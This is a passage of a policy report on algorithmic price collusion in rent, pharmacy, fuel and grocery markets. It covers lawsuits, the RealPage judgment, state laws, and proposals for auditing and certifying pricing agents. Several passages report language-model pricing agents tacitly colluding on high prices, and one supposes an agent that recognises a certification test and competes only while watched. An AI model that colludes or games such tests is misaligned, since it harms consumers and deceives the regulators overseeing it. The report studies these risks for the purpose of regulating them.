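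A choice of brands within a store may protect these shoppers more than competition between stores does. *Why Do Prices Differ Across Stores* (Klein and Siebert, 2025), a study of anti-inflammatory drugs that did not involve algorithms, found that a 10% increase in the number of brands in a store lowered prices by about 10%, and that competition between local stores mattered less. Someone who finds Claritin too expensive can often buy a cheaper version of the same drug in the same shop, but a patient whose medicine has no equivalent doesn't have that option.

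There is little evidence on pharmacy pricing software, and most of it comes from this one study. The study's data cover a single group of non-prescription medicines in one country and end before any retailer could have used a language-model agent.

### The GoodRx lawsuits

Independent pharmacies claim that shared software has also helped companies coordinate the prices they pay for prescription drugs, and that these prices are too low. The lawsuits concern GoodRx's Integrated Savings Program and four benefit managers: CVS Caremark, Express Scripts, MedImpact and Navitus. According to *GoodRx Antitrust Multi-District Litigation* by Keller Rohrback, a law firm that represents the pharmacies, the companies exchanged confidential information through the program and applied a single "lowest negotiated rate" to every claim for a generic drug.

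For example, four benefit managers might have separately agreed to pay a pharmacy $12, $10, $9 and $7 for the same generic. If the allegation is right, the program would let all four pay $7. A pharmacy that bought the drug for $8 would then lose a dollar on every sale, even though it had agreed to the $7 price with only one of them. MLex's *US antitrust cases against GoodRX, PBMs centralized in Rhode Island* (2025) reports that the pharmacies also say they had to pay higher fees on these transactions.

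RealPage's software also pooled competitors' data, but a manager could reject the rent it recommended. The pharmacies say that GoodRx's program applied its price automatically at the point of sale. They stressed this in May 2026 when opposing the companies' motion to dismiss, according to NCPA's *Plaintiffs file response to GoodRx and PBMs’ motion to dismiss* (2026). The NCPA, which represents independent pharmacists and is itself a plaintiff, says the companies agreed to fix prices and did much more than exchange information.

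No court has decided whether any of this is true. The first suits date from late 2024, and in April 2025 a judicial panel sent them to a federal court in Rhode Island. The pharmacies filed a combined complaint in December 2025. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion to dismiss. According to its report for the second quarter of 2026, GoodRx had set aside no money for these suits because it did not consider a loss probable.

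The alleged victims are pharmacies, and some patients may have paid less at the counter. Patients could still be worse off later if low payments forced nearby pharmacies to close. A ban on retailers' pricing agents would not cover the program, because benefit managers are not retailers. A broader ban on shared pricing software might cover it, but it could also end the discount codes that help uninsured people pay less than the pharmacy's list price.

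Benefit managers can also align their payments without such a program. In July 2026 another group of pharmacies sued the benefit manager Prime Therapeutics, alleging that it had agreed with Express Scripts to fix what both paid pharmacies. NCPA's *TRUST LLC sues Prime Therapeutics over price-fixing scheme* (2026) describes the alleged agreement as Prime "renting" its larger competitor's market power.

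### Chile's pharmacy cartel

People can fix medicine prices without pricing agents, as a cartel of three pharmacy chains did in Chile. The chains, Ahumada, Cruz Verde and Salcobrand, had 92% of the market, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *A Blow to Free Competition in the Chilean Pharmaceutical Industry* (2009). Between December 2007 and March 2008 they raised the prices of more than 200 medicines, some by up to 97%. These included treatments for epilepsy and diabetes, which patients can't put off buying.

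The 97% figure is a maximum, and it probably exaggerates the harm. *Gradually Rebuilding a Relationship* (Alé Chilet, 2016) reports that the chains had been earning low or even negative margins for months. If a medicine cost a chain $10 and sold for $9 during that period, a 97% increase would raise its price to $17.73. If the competitive price was $12, patients would be paying 48% too much, which is still far more than the 5.2% estimated for allergy drugs.

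The chains began with a few products and added more over four months, raising the price of each in sharp, staggered steps. Each chain could therefore see whether the others would follow before it risked more of its sales. Supermarkets, which have difficulty coordinating thousands of prices, could use the same gradual approach. The chains began by communicating with each other, unlike Perth's fuel retailers, who took three years to coordinate their prices.

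That communication also led to their conviction. In *Decision No. 119*, Chile's competition tribunal (TDLC) relied on e-mails and on statements from executives at the chains and drug manufacturers, which it matched to the price changes for each medicine. It fined Cruz Verde and Salcobrand about $19 million each, the maximum at the time. The chains already checked each other's prices regularly. If three pricing agents had used those checks to raise prices in the same order, the tribunal would have had the price changes as evidence but no e-mails.

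## Rules on conduct: competition law, court orders and disclosure

Under competition law in America and Europe, a court can punish sellers for coordinating prices only if they had an agreement, or something close to one, so the e-mails used to convict Chile's pharmacy chains would matter there too.

### The missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal statute of 1890, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. American courts take this to require an agreement, which can be unspoken and which customers can prove with circumstantial evidence. An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal whatever its effects. For most other agreements, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits, under the rule of reason.

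If two milk shops both charge 10 because each expects the other to respond to a price cut, they have not made an agreement. Customers who suspect an agreement need evidence beyond the matching prices. This evidence is called "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behaviour that would be irrational in a competitive market, or signs of an ordinary conspiracy. Motive and odd behaviour count for little when a market has only a few sellers, because tacit collusion involves both. Each milk shop has a motive to keep the price at 10 because it profits from it, and neither undercuts the other.

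Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. But a firm may watch its rivals and adapt to them independently, so Article 101 does not forbid tacit collusion either.

A common software supplier can provide the link that the milk shops lack. Lawyers picture a wheel, with the supplier as the hub, its contract with each seller as a spoke, and an agreement among the sellers as the rim. Without that agreement, the sellers have only bought the same product, but they can reach one without meeting. If a software company tells three landlords that it will price all their flats using data from all their leases, and each signs up knowing that the others have heard the same offer, a court could infer that all three accepted a common plan.

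The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in 2016. Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system, had messaged travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The court allowed judges to presume that any agency aware of the message had joined a concerted practice. An agency could rebut this by showing that it had publicly objected, told the authorities, or regularly given larger discounts.

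### Two appeals about the same hotel software

American appeals courts have reached opposite results in two cases about GuestRev, a program from Cendyn that recommends room prices to casino hotels. Hotel rooms are not essential goods in the sense used here, but the legal question is the same for landlords and grocers.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a claim by guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels that used Cendyn's pricing software. According to FindLaw's text of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, each hotel gave Cendyn confidential data, but the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. The hotels had adopted the software over about a decade and could reject its recommendations, although Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90% of them.

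The guests had claimed that the hotels agreed to follow the software, but they dropped that claim on appeal. The judges therefore decided only whether the separate licences, taken together, restrained trade, and held that they did not. They reasoned that a hotel that buys pricing advice has as much reason as before to undercut its neighbour, even if the neighbour buys the same advice and both know it. They compared the software to market research. If every hotel learns that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out while still competing with each other.

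That comparison is less convincing for software that sets prices. In Harrington's model, buyers lose when competitors use pricing software from the same designer, even though the sellers have no agreement with each other. The judges also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding control of its prices to an outside company. A seller comes close to this when it gives an outside supplier's autonomous agent the final say on prices. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

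Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City had more success in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), where the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reinstated their complaint after a district judge had dismissed it. These guests did allege pooling. They claimed that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy, received recommendations based on every hotel's data, and understood that the others were doing the same. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, that only staff with special permission could override one, and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so.

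The guests alleged that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. A casino hotel loses more than the room rate when a room stays empty, because the missing guest would probably have gambled. In 2017 gambling brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue and rooms only 11%.

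That claims more than these figures support. American consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, which accounts for more than half of the increase. The Hard Rock hotel, which opened in 2018 and is also a defendant, had no clear price trend and mostly rising occupancy. At this stage, however, the judges had to treat the allegations as true and decide only whether an agreement was plausible, so the guests still have to prove their case.

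The acceptance rate was the same in both complaints, so it cannot explain the different results. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks courts are converging on pooled non-public data as the dividing line. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts. That conflict is narrower than it looks, because the Ninth Circuit never ruled on the kind of claim that the Third Circuit revived.

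The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, warned the Third Circuit against criminalising an industry's use of common software. It asked whether filling stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The judges replied that the Atlantic City complaint alleged much more than that, since it claimed the hotels had let a single hub coordinate prices for most of the market.

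### What RealPage may and may not do

A federal court approved the judgment against RealPage in May 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains the settlement terms.

The judgment sets separate rules for the daily calculation of rents and for training the models behind it. In the daily calculation, RealPage may no longer use other owners' non-public data, except for buildings with less than two years of their own records. Even for those buildings, it may use such data only if they come from outside the building's metropolitan area and the owner has no comparable building. For training, RealPage may use other owners' data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. Data from a one-year lease that began in January 2026 would become available in early 2027.

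An owner can't tell from year-old rents that a rival cut its price last week, so such data are of little use for enforcing a tacit understanding. They could still cause the error that Calder-Wang and Kim mention, in which software estimates that tenants hardly respond to rent. The judgment reduces this risk by allowing only one model to be trained on other owners' rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer.

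Models trained on pooled data face strict geographic limits. They may identify only nationwide effects, or statewide ones in the case of the three main AIRM models. A landlord in San Diego can learn very little about the building next door from a statewide pattern. RealPage also may not use the same artificial demand curve (one it created without real leases or other private data) for competing owners in one metropolitan area. This limits how similar competitors' software can be even when they share no data.

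The software may still accept its own recommendations automatically, but only within limits the landlord sets, which the judgment does not cap. Other terms address the features that allegedly favoured rent increases. The limit on daily changes must be the same for increases and decreases, the software may not lower its target number of leases to justify a higher rent, and RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

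The software may still use public data, including any asking rent that a landlord gives to someone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. The ban on using non-public data in daily pricing also does not cover information about a rival's building that a landlord enters himself. RealPage may not train models on this information or share it with other owners, but apparently may use it to price that landlord's own flats. If the landlord got it by phoning a competitor, the call might be evidence of an illegal agreement, but an investigator would first have to find out about the call.

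The government chooses a monitor, the court appoints them, and RealPage pays them. The monitor can inspect RealPage's code, see how it trains its models, and interview its staff, but their annual reports go to the government and generally stay confidential. The monitor serves for three years, which can be extended by 18 months. The judgment lasts for seven years unless the government ends it after four. If the government decides within five years that the terms have not fully remedied the harm, it can ask the court for additional terms.

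RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The government received eight public comments on the settlement and stood by its terms, according to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). Whether the terms will lower rents is uncertain. Shared software was linked to higher rents even among LRO users, who did not automatically pool lease data, so ending the pooling may remove only part of the effect.

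### Settlements with landlords and renters

Several landlords have also settled. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, lists proposed judgments for Greystar and LivCor. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

In its July 2026 settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge, the Department of Justice set out a theory that does not require landlords to make promises to each other. Under this theory, landlords agree with RealPage to align their prices when they license software that uses shared private data and understand that doing so will probably align those prices. The settlement leaves the theory untested. Under a related landlord judgment, as the Department describes it, information does not become non-public merely because a third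 party sells it by subscription. Landlords could therefore still learn a good deal about their rivals from a data service.

Renters have also brought class actions. In October 2025 Greystar and 25 other property companies agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle with them. That is about a ninth of the $1.26 billion a year that Calder-Wang and Kim's monthly estimate implies nationwide, although not every landlord who used the software took part in the settlement.

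### California's AB 325 and New York's price label

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The definition covers public as well as confidential data, and would even include a spreadsheet formula that two filling stations both used to follow a third station's prices.

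Using such an algorithm is illegal only if it is part of a conspiracy, which state law already prohibited, or if the user or supplier coerces someone into adopting the recommended price. The law does not define coercion, which requires no agreement between competitors. RealPage's advisers allegedly took disagreements over rent to a manager's superior, and a court might regard that as either coercion or ordinary customer service. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's ban on algorithms that rely on non-public competitor data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

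The law may matter more for how lawsuits begin. A complaint under California's competition law now has to make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could make it easier for customers to reach the stage where they can demand e-mails and computer code, though they would still have to prove a conspiracy at trial. A companion law raised the maximum criminal penalty for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

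New York requires a business that sets a price using a customer's personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", as set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*. The requirement took effect in November 2025, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*. BCLP's *New York's Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms* notes that the state's attorney general can seek $1,000 for each violation, but customers cannot sue under the law themselves.

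The supermarket that used loyalty-card records to set egg prices would have to display this notice, but the two that tacitly kept eggs at $5 would not. The notice also wouldn't show shoppers whether other customers pay more or less. A notice naming the seller's pricing software would help more against collusion, because researchers could see which sellers use it instead of inferring this from prices.

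### Collective dominance in Europe

Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids dominant firms to abuse their position, could apply to tacit collusion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102*, issued on 3 September 2026, confirm that firms can become collectively dominant through tacit coordination, without any agreement.

The Commission sets four conditions. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding, see whether the others keep to it, and expect consequences if they depart from it. Outside competitors and customers must also be unable to upset the arrangement, and customers for essential goods are badly placed to do so.

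According to the guidelines, algorithms from platforms or other third parties may help even dissimilar firms to coordinate, and artificial intelligence may make rivals' behaviour easier to observe. The Commission expects the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. It would not have to prove that firms had threatened to retaliate or had done so, because the prospect of a return to normal competition can be enough to deter a firm from cutting its prices.

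This description fits the milk shops well but some of the simulated markets badly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' random seller never responds to a price cut, and there was little sign that Lee's Gemini agents that stayed at a price of 3.00 did so to avoid retaliation.

Even if all four conditions hold, dominance is lawful unless the firms abuse it. The guidelines mainly explain abuses that exclude competitors. They mention excessive pricing as a separate abuse but do not set out how to prove it. An authority would have to show that the price was too high, which again requires estimating a competitive price. The guidelines do not bind the EU courts. The Commission also acknowledges that enforcement against tacitly coordinating firms has been rare.

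### Three cases under the current rules

The table below applies these rules to landlords who use software that pools their private rent data, grocers who separately choose the same public language model, and filling stations whose separate agents learn to match prices.

| Rule | Landlords with pooled data | Grocers with the same model | Filling stations with separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Probably applies if each landlord knows the others take part | Does not apply without an agreement | Does not apply without an agreement |
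| Article 101 | Probably applies if each landlord knows the others take part | Does not apply without an agreement or concerted practice | Does not apply without an agreement or concerted practice |
| RealPage judgment | Applies only to RealPage | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| AB 325 | Applies if there is a conspiracy or coercion | May fit the definition, but still requires conspiracy or coercion | Does not apply if each station has its own software |
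| New York's label | Applies only if prices use personal data | Applies only if prices use personal data | Applies only if prices use personal data |
| Article 102 | Might apply if the landlords are dominant and abuse it | Might apply if the grocers are dominant and abuse it | Might apply if the stations are dominant and abuse it |

If the landlords did not know that the supplier was pooling their data, a court would struggle to find an agreement among them, although their tenants would pay the same rent either way.

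The grocers could end up with similar prices simply because the model tends to start from a particular price, as Lee's agents did. Under the reasoning in *Gibson*, a grocer may choose a model even if it knows its competitor uses the same one. The case would change if the grocers agreed on which model to use or what instructions to give it, or if both knew that the model's supplier was using one grocer's confidential sales data to advise the other.

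No current American rule clearly applies to the filling stations. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair methods of competition and does not always require an agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court overturned the commission's attempt to use it against four makers of petrol additives, which had independently adopted practices that made it easier to keep prices high. In Europe, an authority could possibly act against the stations under Article 102, but it would need to prove both collective dominance and abuse. Germany's small number of large fuel companies would help to prove collective dominance only if the companies acted together.

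### Forbidding the pricing rule itself

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Harrington proposed closing this gap by making certain pricing rules illegal in themselves. He argued that courts look for communication between people because they cannot observe a manager's private plan to punish a price cut. With a pricing program, an investigator can read the code or give the program invented prices and see how it responds. The law could therefore forbid the strategy that keeps prices high, whether or not the sellers communicated.

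A milk shop might program its software to charge 10 if the other shop charged 10 yesterday, and otherwise to charge 2. Harrington wants to ban this sort of rule because it rewards a rival for keeping its price up and punishes it for a cut. A rule to charge one less than the other shop, but never below 2, should remain legal. To identify harmful rules more generally, he suggested running learning programs in simulated markets and comparing the rules that emerge when prices are high with those that emerge when they are competitive. Researchers could then test how prices change when the programs cannot use the suspect rules.

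The main objection is that harmful pricing rules are hard to tell from ordinary competition, since a competitive seller also cuts its price when a rival does. In Brown and MacKay's example, a ban on close matching would apply to the wrong seller. A ban on threats would not cover the seller that prices at random or its learning rival.

Regulators could limit the ban to extreme punishments. A shop that keeps its price at 2 for a month after its rival has returned to 10 is giving up sales at higher prices, which is hard to explain as competition. But a ban this narrow would miss milder responses, such as those of the agents that Fish and colleagues tested.

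Language-model agents make the proposal harder to apply because they have no written pricing rule for an investigator to read. How an agent responds to a price cut depends on the model, the seller's instructions and the notes from earlier periods. A grocer that wanted to obey the law would have to find out how its agent responds to price cuts, then check again whenever the supplier updated the model.

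## Monitoring, audits and certification

An authority that wants to check a grocer's pricing agent can screen prices from outside, test the agent or the data it produces, or make the grocer keep records of its instructions to the agent and the agent's actions. Screening requires little data beyond the prices themselves, but it cannot explain them. A test shows how an agent sets prices, but only in the conditions tested. Records help mostly once someone suspects a problem.

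### Screening prices from outside

Suppose two grocers in the logit market of Calvano and colleagues both raise a product's price from 1.47 to 1.80. If the product still costs them 1, they have moved 72% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. But if their supplier now charges 1.38, then 1.80 is the competitive price. Each grocer has 0.408 of the buyers at that price, so the earlier pricing rule with the new cost gives 1.38 + 0.25/(1 − 0.408) = 1.80. The prices are the same in both cases, so an auditor would also need to know the grocers' costs to tell them apart.

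The authority could ask for the supplier's invoices. If they show that the cost rose only to 1.10, the competitive price is 1.56, and the cost increase does not explain the remaining 0.24 of the new price. The authority could also look at shops that buy from the same supplier but have no competitor nearby. A higher cost should raise prices at those shops too, whereas prices there would not be affected if the two grocers had only stopped competing. The German fuel researchers used a similar comparison.

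An authority that saw only the current price would be worse off, because it would also need to know how readily buyers switch. If buyers' tastes varied twice as much as it assumed (0.5 instead of 0.25 in the formula), the competitive price would be 1.80 even at a cost of 1. Prices from before the sellers adopted agents help, because if the price used to be 1.47 at the same cost, buyers probably switch more readily than that.

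Changes in demand make screening harder still. In the simulations of *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning sellers kept up tacit collusion by charging less when demand was strong, which is when a seller has the most to gain from undercutting. An authority might easily mistake those price cuts for competition. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes comparing market prices with computed competitive and collusive baselines, but an authority would need a good model of costs and demand to compute them. Fuel is the easiest of the four markets to screen, because price reports are compulsory in Germany and the wholesale price is public.

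Britain's CMA said in March 2026 that it is screening for algorithmic collusion with machine learning and agentic AI, alongside older tools. It also has staff who can investigate a pricing system's outcomes and how people use it. It treats the results as one part of the evidence, not as a replacement for legal and economic analysis. It also cites AI for finding bid rigging in public procurement and agents for finding breaches of consumer law. It gives no error rates for any of these tools.

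The CMA also offers up to £250,000 to people who report cartels, and its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Neither helps much when two agents have reached high prices by themselves, because there is no agreement to report. The CMA may still be able to act, since in a market investigation it can remedy coordination without establishing that the firms had any common understanding. A screen that finds tacit collusion is therefore more useful in Britain than in the United States.

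### The regret audit

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that requires neither the seller's code nor its exact costs. The auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned per period if it had consistently replaced one price with another, for instance by charging 9 every time it actually charged 10. This missed profit is called regret, and it should shrink over time if the seller is learning to compete.

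The milk shop that shares the customer at 10 earns 5 a day and could have earned 9 by cutting its price, so its regret is 4. Its owner cannot defend the higher price by saying that a cut would have started a price war, because the audit counts only same-day profit.

The researchers' own two-seller example is less extreme. With its prices multiplied by ten, the sellers' costs are $1 and $2, and 1,000 buyers a day each value the two products at random amounts between $0 and $10. The sellers charge about $5.00 and $5.50 if they compete, and about $6.00 and $6.60 if they collude. While the second seller charges $6.60, the first sells 942 − 100 × p units a day at any price p, in dollars, up to $6.60.

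| First seller's price | Sales a day | Profit if its cost is $1 | Profit if its cost is $2.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.20 | 422 | $1,773 | $1,098 |
| $6.00 | 342 | $1,711 | $1,163 |
| $6.60 | 282 | $1,580 | $1,129 |

The seller's true cost is $1, and it gives up $62 a day by charging $6.00, so a sufficiently strict audit using that cost would catch it. If the auditor considers a cost of $2.60 plausible, $6.00 looks like the best available price and the seller passes. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows this happening by accident in the same market. Simple Q-learning sellers settled at prices above the competitive level, and one seller's estimated regret was four times as high at its true cost as at an assumed cost three times as high. An auditor therefore has to investigate costs, though establishing a plausible range is enough.

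The audit checks each price separately because a single average can hide collusion. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at $5 or less, and charges them $3 and everyone else $6.60. The seller couldn't earn more by charging every buyer the same price, but it would earn more by lowering only the $6.60 price to $6.00.

Other supracompetitive outcomes would pass:

- A slow filling station with a fast rival charges the most profitable price it can. Whenever it tries a lower one, the rival's software follows at once, so its daily sales data show no missed profit.
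- A common supplier could recommend the highest prices that each landlord would still follow out of self-interest. Hartline and colleagues deliberately allow sellers' prices to move together, since competitors all respond to the same demand.
- The learning seller of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues passes any audit that leaves out its randomly pricing rival.

On the other hand, the audit would catch Lee's Gemini agents that stayed at 3.00, which a ban on punishing rivals would miss.

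A larger practical problem is the amount of data the audit needs. To estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charges, the auditor needs the seller to pick some prices at random and log the probabilities. When a price with a 2% chance of selection comes up, the auditor counts the result fifty times. Suppose there are ten possible prices, each with at least a 1% chance, and each round is one buyer. To be 95% sure of distinguishing regret as large as in the table from regret half that size, the researchers' formula requires nearly two trillion rounds. That number is a worst-case guarantee, and a practical test might need far fewer. But the audit adds a margin of error to the estimate, so a seller with too few data fails even if it competes. A large online retailer might pass such a test, but a landlord who signs a hundred leases a year could not.

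Two of the audit's designers have since argued against the alternative, which is to stop algorithms from exchanging any information, even implicitly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) proved in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a broad class of learning programs cannot learn to price well without generating useful information about each other. They count California's AB 325 among the laws that conflict with this result. That seems too harsh, because AB 325 punishes only conspiracy and coercion.

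### Questioning the program

An authority with access to a pricing program can test what the program would charge in situations that never arose. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) developed such a test in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. It does not use data on costs, sales or the competitive price.

Suppose both milk shops charge 10 if yesterday's prices were both 10 or both 2, and otherwise charge 2. After any other pair of prices, the shops spend one day at 2 and then return to 10. If an auditor draws an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that follows, nearly every route back to 10 passes through the point where both shops charge 2. Two shops that compete go straight to 2 from any pair of prices, so their diagram has no such bottleneck.

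Eschenbaum and Meylahn computed several measures of this pattern for 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs. The best three had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the sellers' extra profit, which is good enough for choosing whom to investigate but too weak to convict anyone. The test also misses programs that would respond to a price cut by keeping prices low forever, because they never return to the high price. It requires a fixed program with a manageable number of situations, whereas a language-model agent may respond to a hundred past periods and its own notes.

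### Records of instructions and decisions

*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) argues that firms should disclose the instructions they give pricing agents and whether the agents can see competitors' information. An investigator who had the instructions, the model version, the data the agent saw and the agent's notes could rerun a past decision and see whether different notes would have changed the price, as Fish and colleagues did in their experiments. This works only while the supplier still offers that model version.

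Auditors can learn little from an agent's instructions alone. Jain and Kiran had two Gemini agents decide how much of two products to make. When the agents were told to be efficient, each took over one product within two rounds. Agents told to dominate the market had only partly divided it after five. The experiment was very small, but it is consistent with Fish and colleagues' finding that innocent wording can lead to high prices. Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading an agent's written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard either. Investigators therefore need access to the agent itself as well as its instructions and written reasoning, much as the RealPage monitor can inspect code and model training.

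### Changing the instructions or the incentives

The CMA advises firms that use language models for pricing to test different wordings and consider explicitly instructing the models not to collude, but that instruction can raise prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments with a small DeepSeek model in the usual two-seller market. Agents told to maximise profit charged an average of 1.67. When the researchers also told them to avoid collusion, the average rose to 1.90, and adding a definition of a cartel raised it to 2.07. The agents seem to have become confused, since they also earned less. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. Fines from a second agent acting as a warden barely changed the small model's price, while an adjustment inside the model lowered it to 1.49, almost the competitive level.

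*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three interventions using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two instructions from Fish and colleagues, with seven runs of each combination.

| Intervention | Price when told not to undermine profitability | Price when told that undercutting sells more | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
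| Penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The warning helped, but six of the seven markets with the first instruction stayed above the competitive price, compared with three under the penalty. Garra deducted the penalty from each agent's profit based on its accumulated overcharge and a probability of detection that rose with market prices. The agents never learned the formula and saw only that high prices earned them less profit. A real authority could not easily copy this, because calculating the overcharge requires knowing the competitive price.

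The extra seller did not discount aggressively, drawing its prices from around 1.47, yet it pushed the agents' prices below the competitive price. This result concerns competition more than monitoring, and someone would have to pay for the extra seller. An authority also should not expect one remedy to suit every agent, since Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that models respond differently to the same intervention.

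### Certification before use

The paper that tested the warden also argues that sellers should have to certify reasoning agents before the agents make market decisions. It claims that such agents tend towards tacit collusion by default. Because neither the seller's instructions nor the agent's reasoning gives a court reliable evidence of intent, the researchers would require the seller to show in advance that its agent competes. They add that the law tolerates tacit collusion on the assumption that sellers find it hard to sustain.

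The claim about default behaviour is too broad, because the paper's main evidence comes from one small model and Lee's market with four different models was nearly competitive. The legal argument is stronger. A court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals, but a regulator could order it to use a different agent.

The researchers outline the test but do not design it in full. Examiners would keep the test markets secret and change them often. They would run the agent against copies of itself and against rivals known to collude or compete, then judge it by its prices and profits. Making no extra profit would not be enough to pass, because the agents that received the definition of a cartel made almost none while charging more than a monopolist would. The certificate would apply to fixed instructions, and any later change to them or to the model would void it.

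Examiners set the costs and demand in a test market, so they know the competitive price exactly, but they don't know whether the agent will behave the same way in a real market. The researchers argue that simple test markets probably understate collusion, because real ones have stable competitors and predictable seasons. But real markets also have changing costs, which should make coordination harder. The researchers acknowledge that an agent might also recognise the test and compete only while examiners are watching, as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions during inspections.

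A more basic difficulty is that an agent's behaviour depends on its rivals. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired trained programs with partners they had not trained with, collusion broke down, so a program could pass a test against unfamiliar programs and still collude with its usual competitor. In Lee's experiments, Gemini and Claude agents kept prices high in one mixture of models but not in another. Showing an agent summaries instead of raw prices can also change the outcome. Testing against varied rivals helps, but if ten models were on sale, a seller with three competitors could face 220 combinations of them, without counting differences in their instructions. A grocer's certified agent could begin to collude when a nearby shop switched to another supplier's pricing agent.

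Narrow certificates, each covering one product in one region, would be more reliable, but they would be expensive for a supermarket with thousands of products, and a corner shop might not be able to afford even one. The researchers also consider broad certificates that cover a model in many uses. These would be cheaper but would depend even more on the model behaving in use as it did in the test. Either kind would leave a gap if it applied only to reasoning agents, because a fixed pricing rule written by a language model would need no certificate.

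## Bans already enacted and what is known of their effects

American states and cities have started to ban some pricing software without testing it first. The rent laws mostly target software that combines data from several landlords, and the grocery laws target prices based on a shopper's personal data. Neither kind of law keeps pricing agents out of a market, because a seller can still use an agent that avoids the banned practice.

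### New York's rent law

New York was the first state to ban rent-setting algorithms, according to Multifamily Dive. Its law took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers software that performs a "coordinating function". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines this as collecting data on rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords under separate ownership, processing the data by computer, and recommending rents or other lease terms to a landlord.

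Under the law, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such a recommendation has made an unlawful agreement. Tenants therefore don't need to prove that landlords agreed on anything; proving this is the main obstacle in ordinary competition cases. A separate clause forbids helping landlords agree not to compete, for example by licensing this kind of software. The attorney general can enforce the law, and private parties can sue for three times their losses plus legal fees, according to HGAR's *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools*.

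The law does not explicitly exempt public data. HSF Kramer's *New York’s prohibition on algorithmic rental pricing programs goes into effect* (2025) suggests that a court could still limit the law to non-public data, because it refers to information collected "from" landlords. Without that limit, a landlord could break the law by using a spreadsheet. If a landlord types in two neighbours' advertised rents and a formula suggests charging $20 less than their average, the spreadsheet arguably meets all three parts of the definition, which covers software that works "on its own or with human assistance".

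An autonomous agent might fall outside the law more easily than the spreadsheet, because if it posts rents itself, its owner could argue that it never recommends anything to a landlord. A court might well reject that argument, but the law's wording fits RealPage's products better than it fits agents. The law also permits software that uses only a landlord's own data, although hiding rivals' prices did not always restore competition in Bichler and colleagues' simulations.

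### City ordinances

Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 city and county ordinances on rent-setting software. The table compares seven of them with New York's law.

| Place | In force since | Software covered | Who may sue | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 | Software that uses rivals' non-public data | Tenants | $1,000 per violation |
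| Philadelphia | February 2025 | Rent-setting algorithms | Tenants | $2,000 per violation or triple damages |
| Providence | May 2025 | Rent-setting algorithms | The city | $500 a day per violation |
| San Diego | June 2025 | Similar to San Francisco | Tenants | $1,000 per violation |
| Jersey City | June 2025 | Algorithmic rent coordination services | Public and private parties | $2,000 a day |
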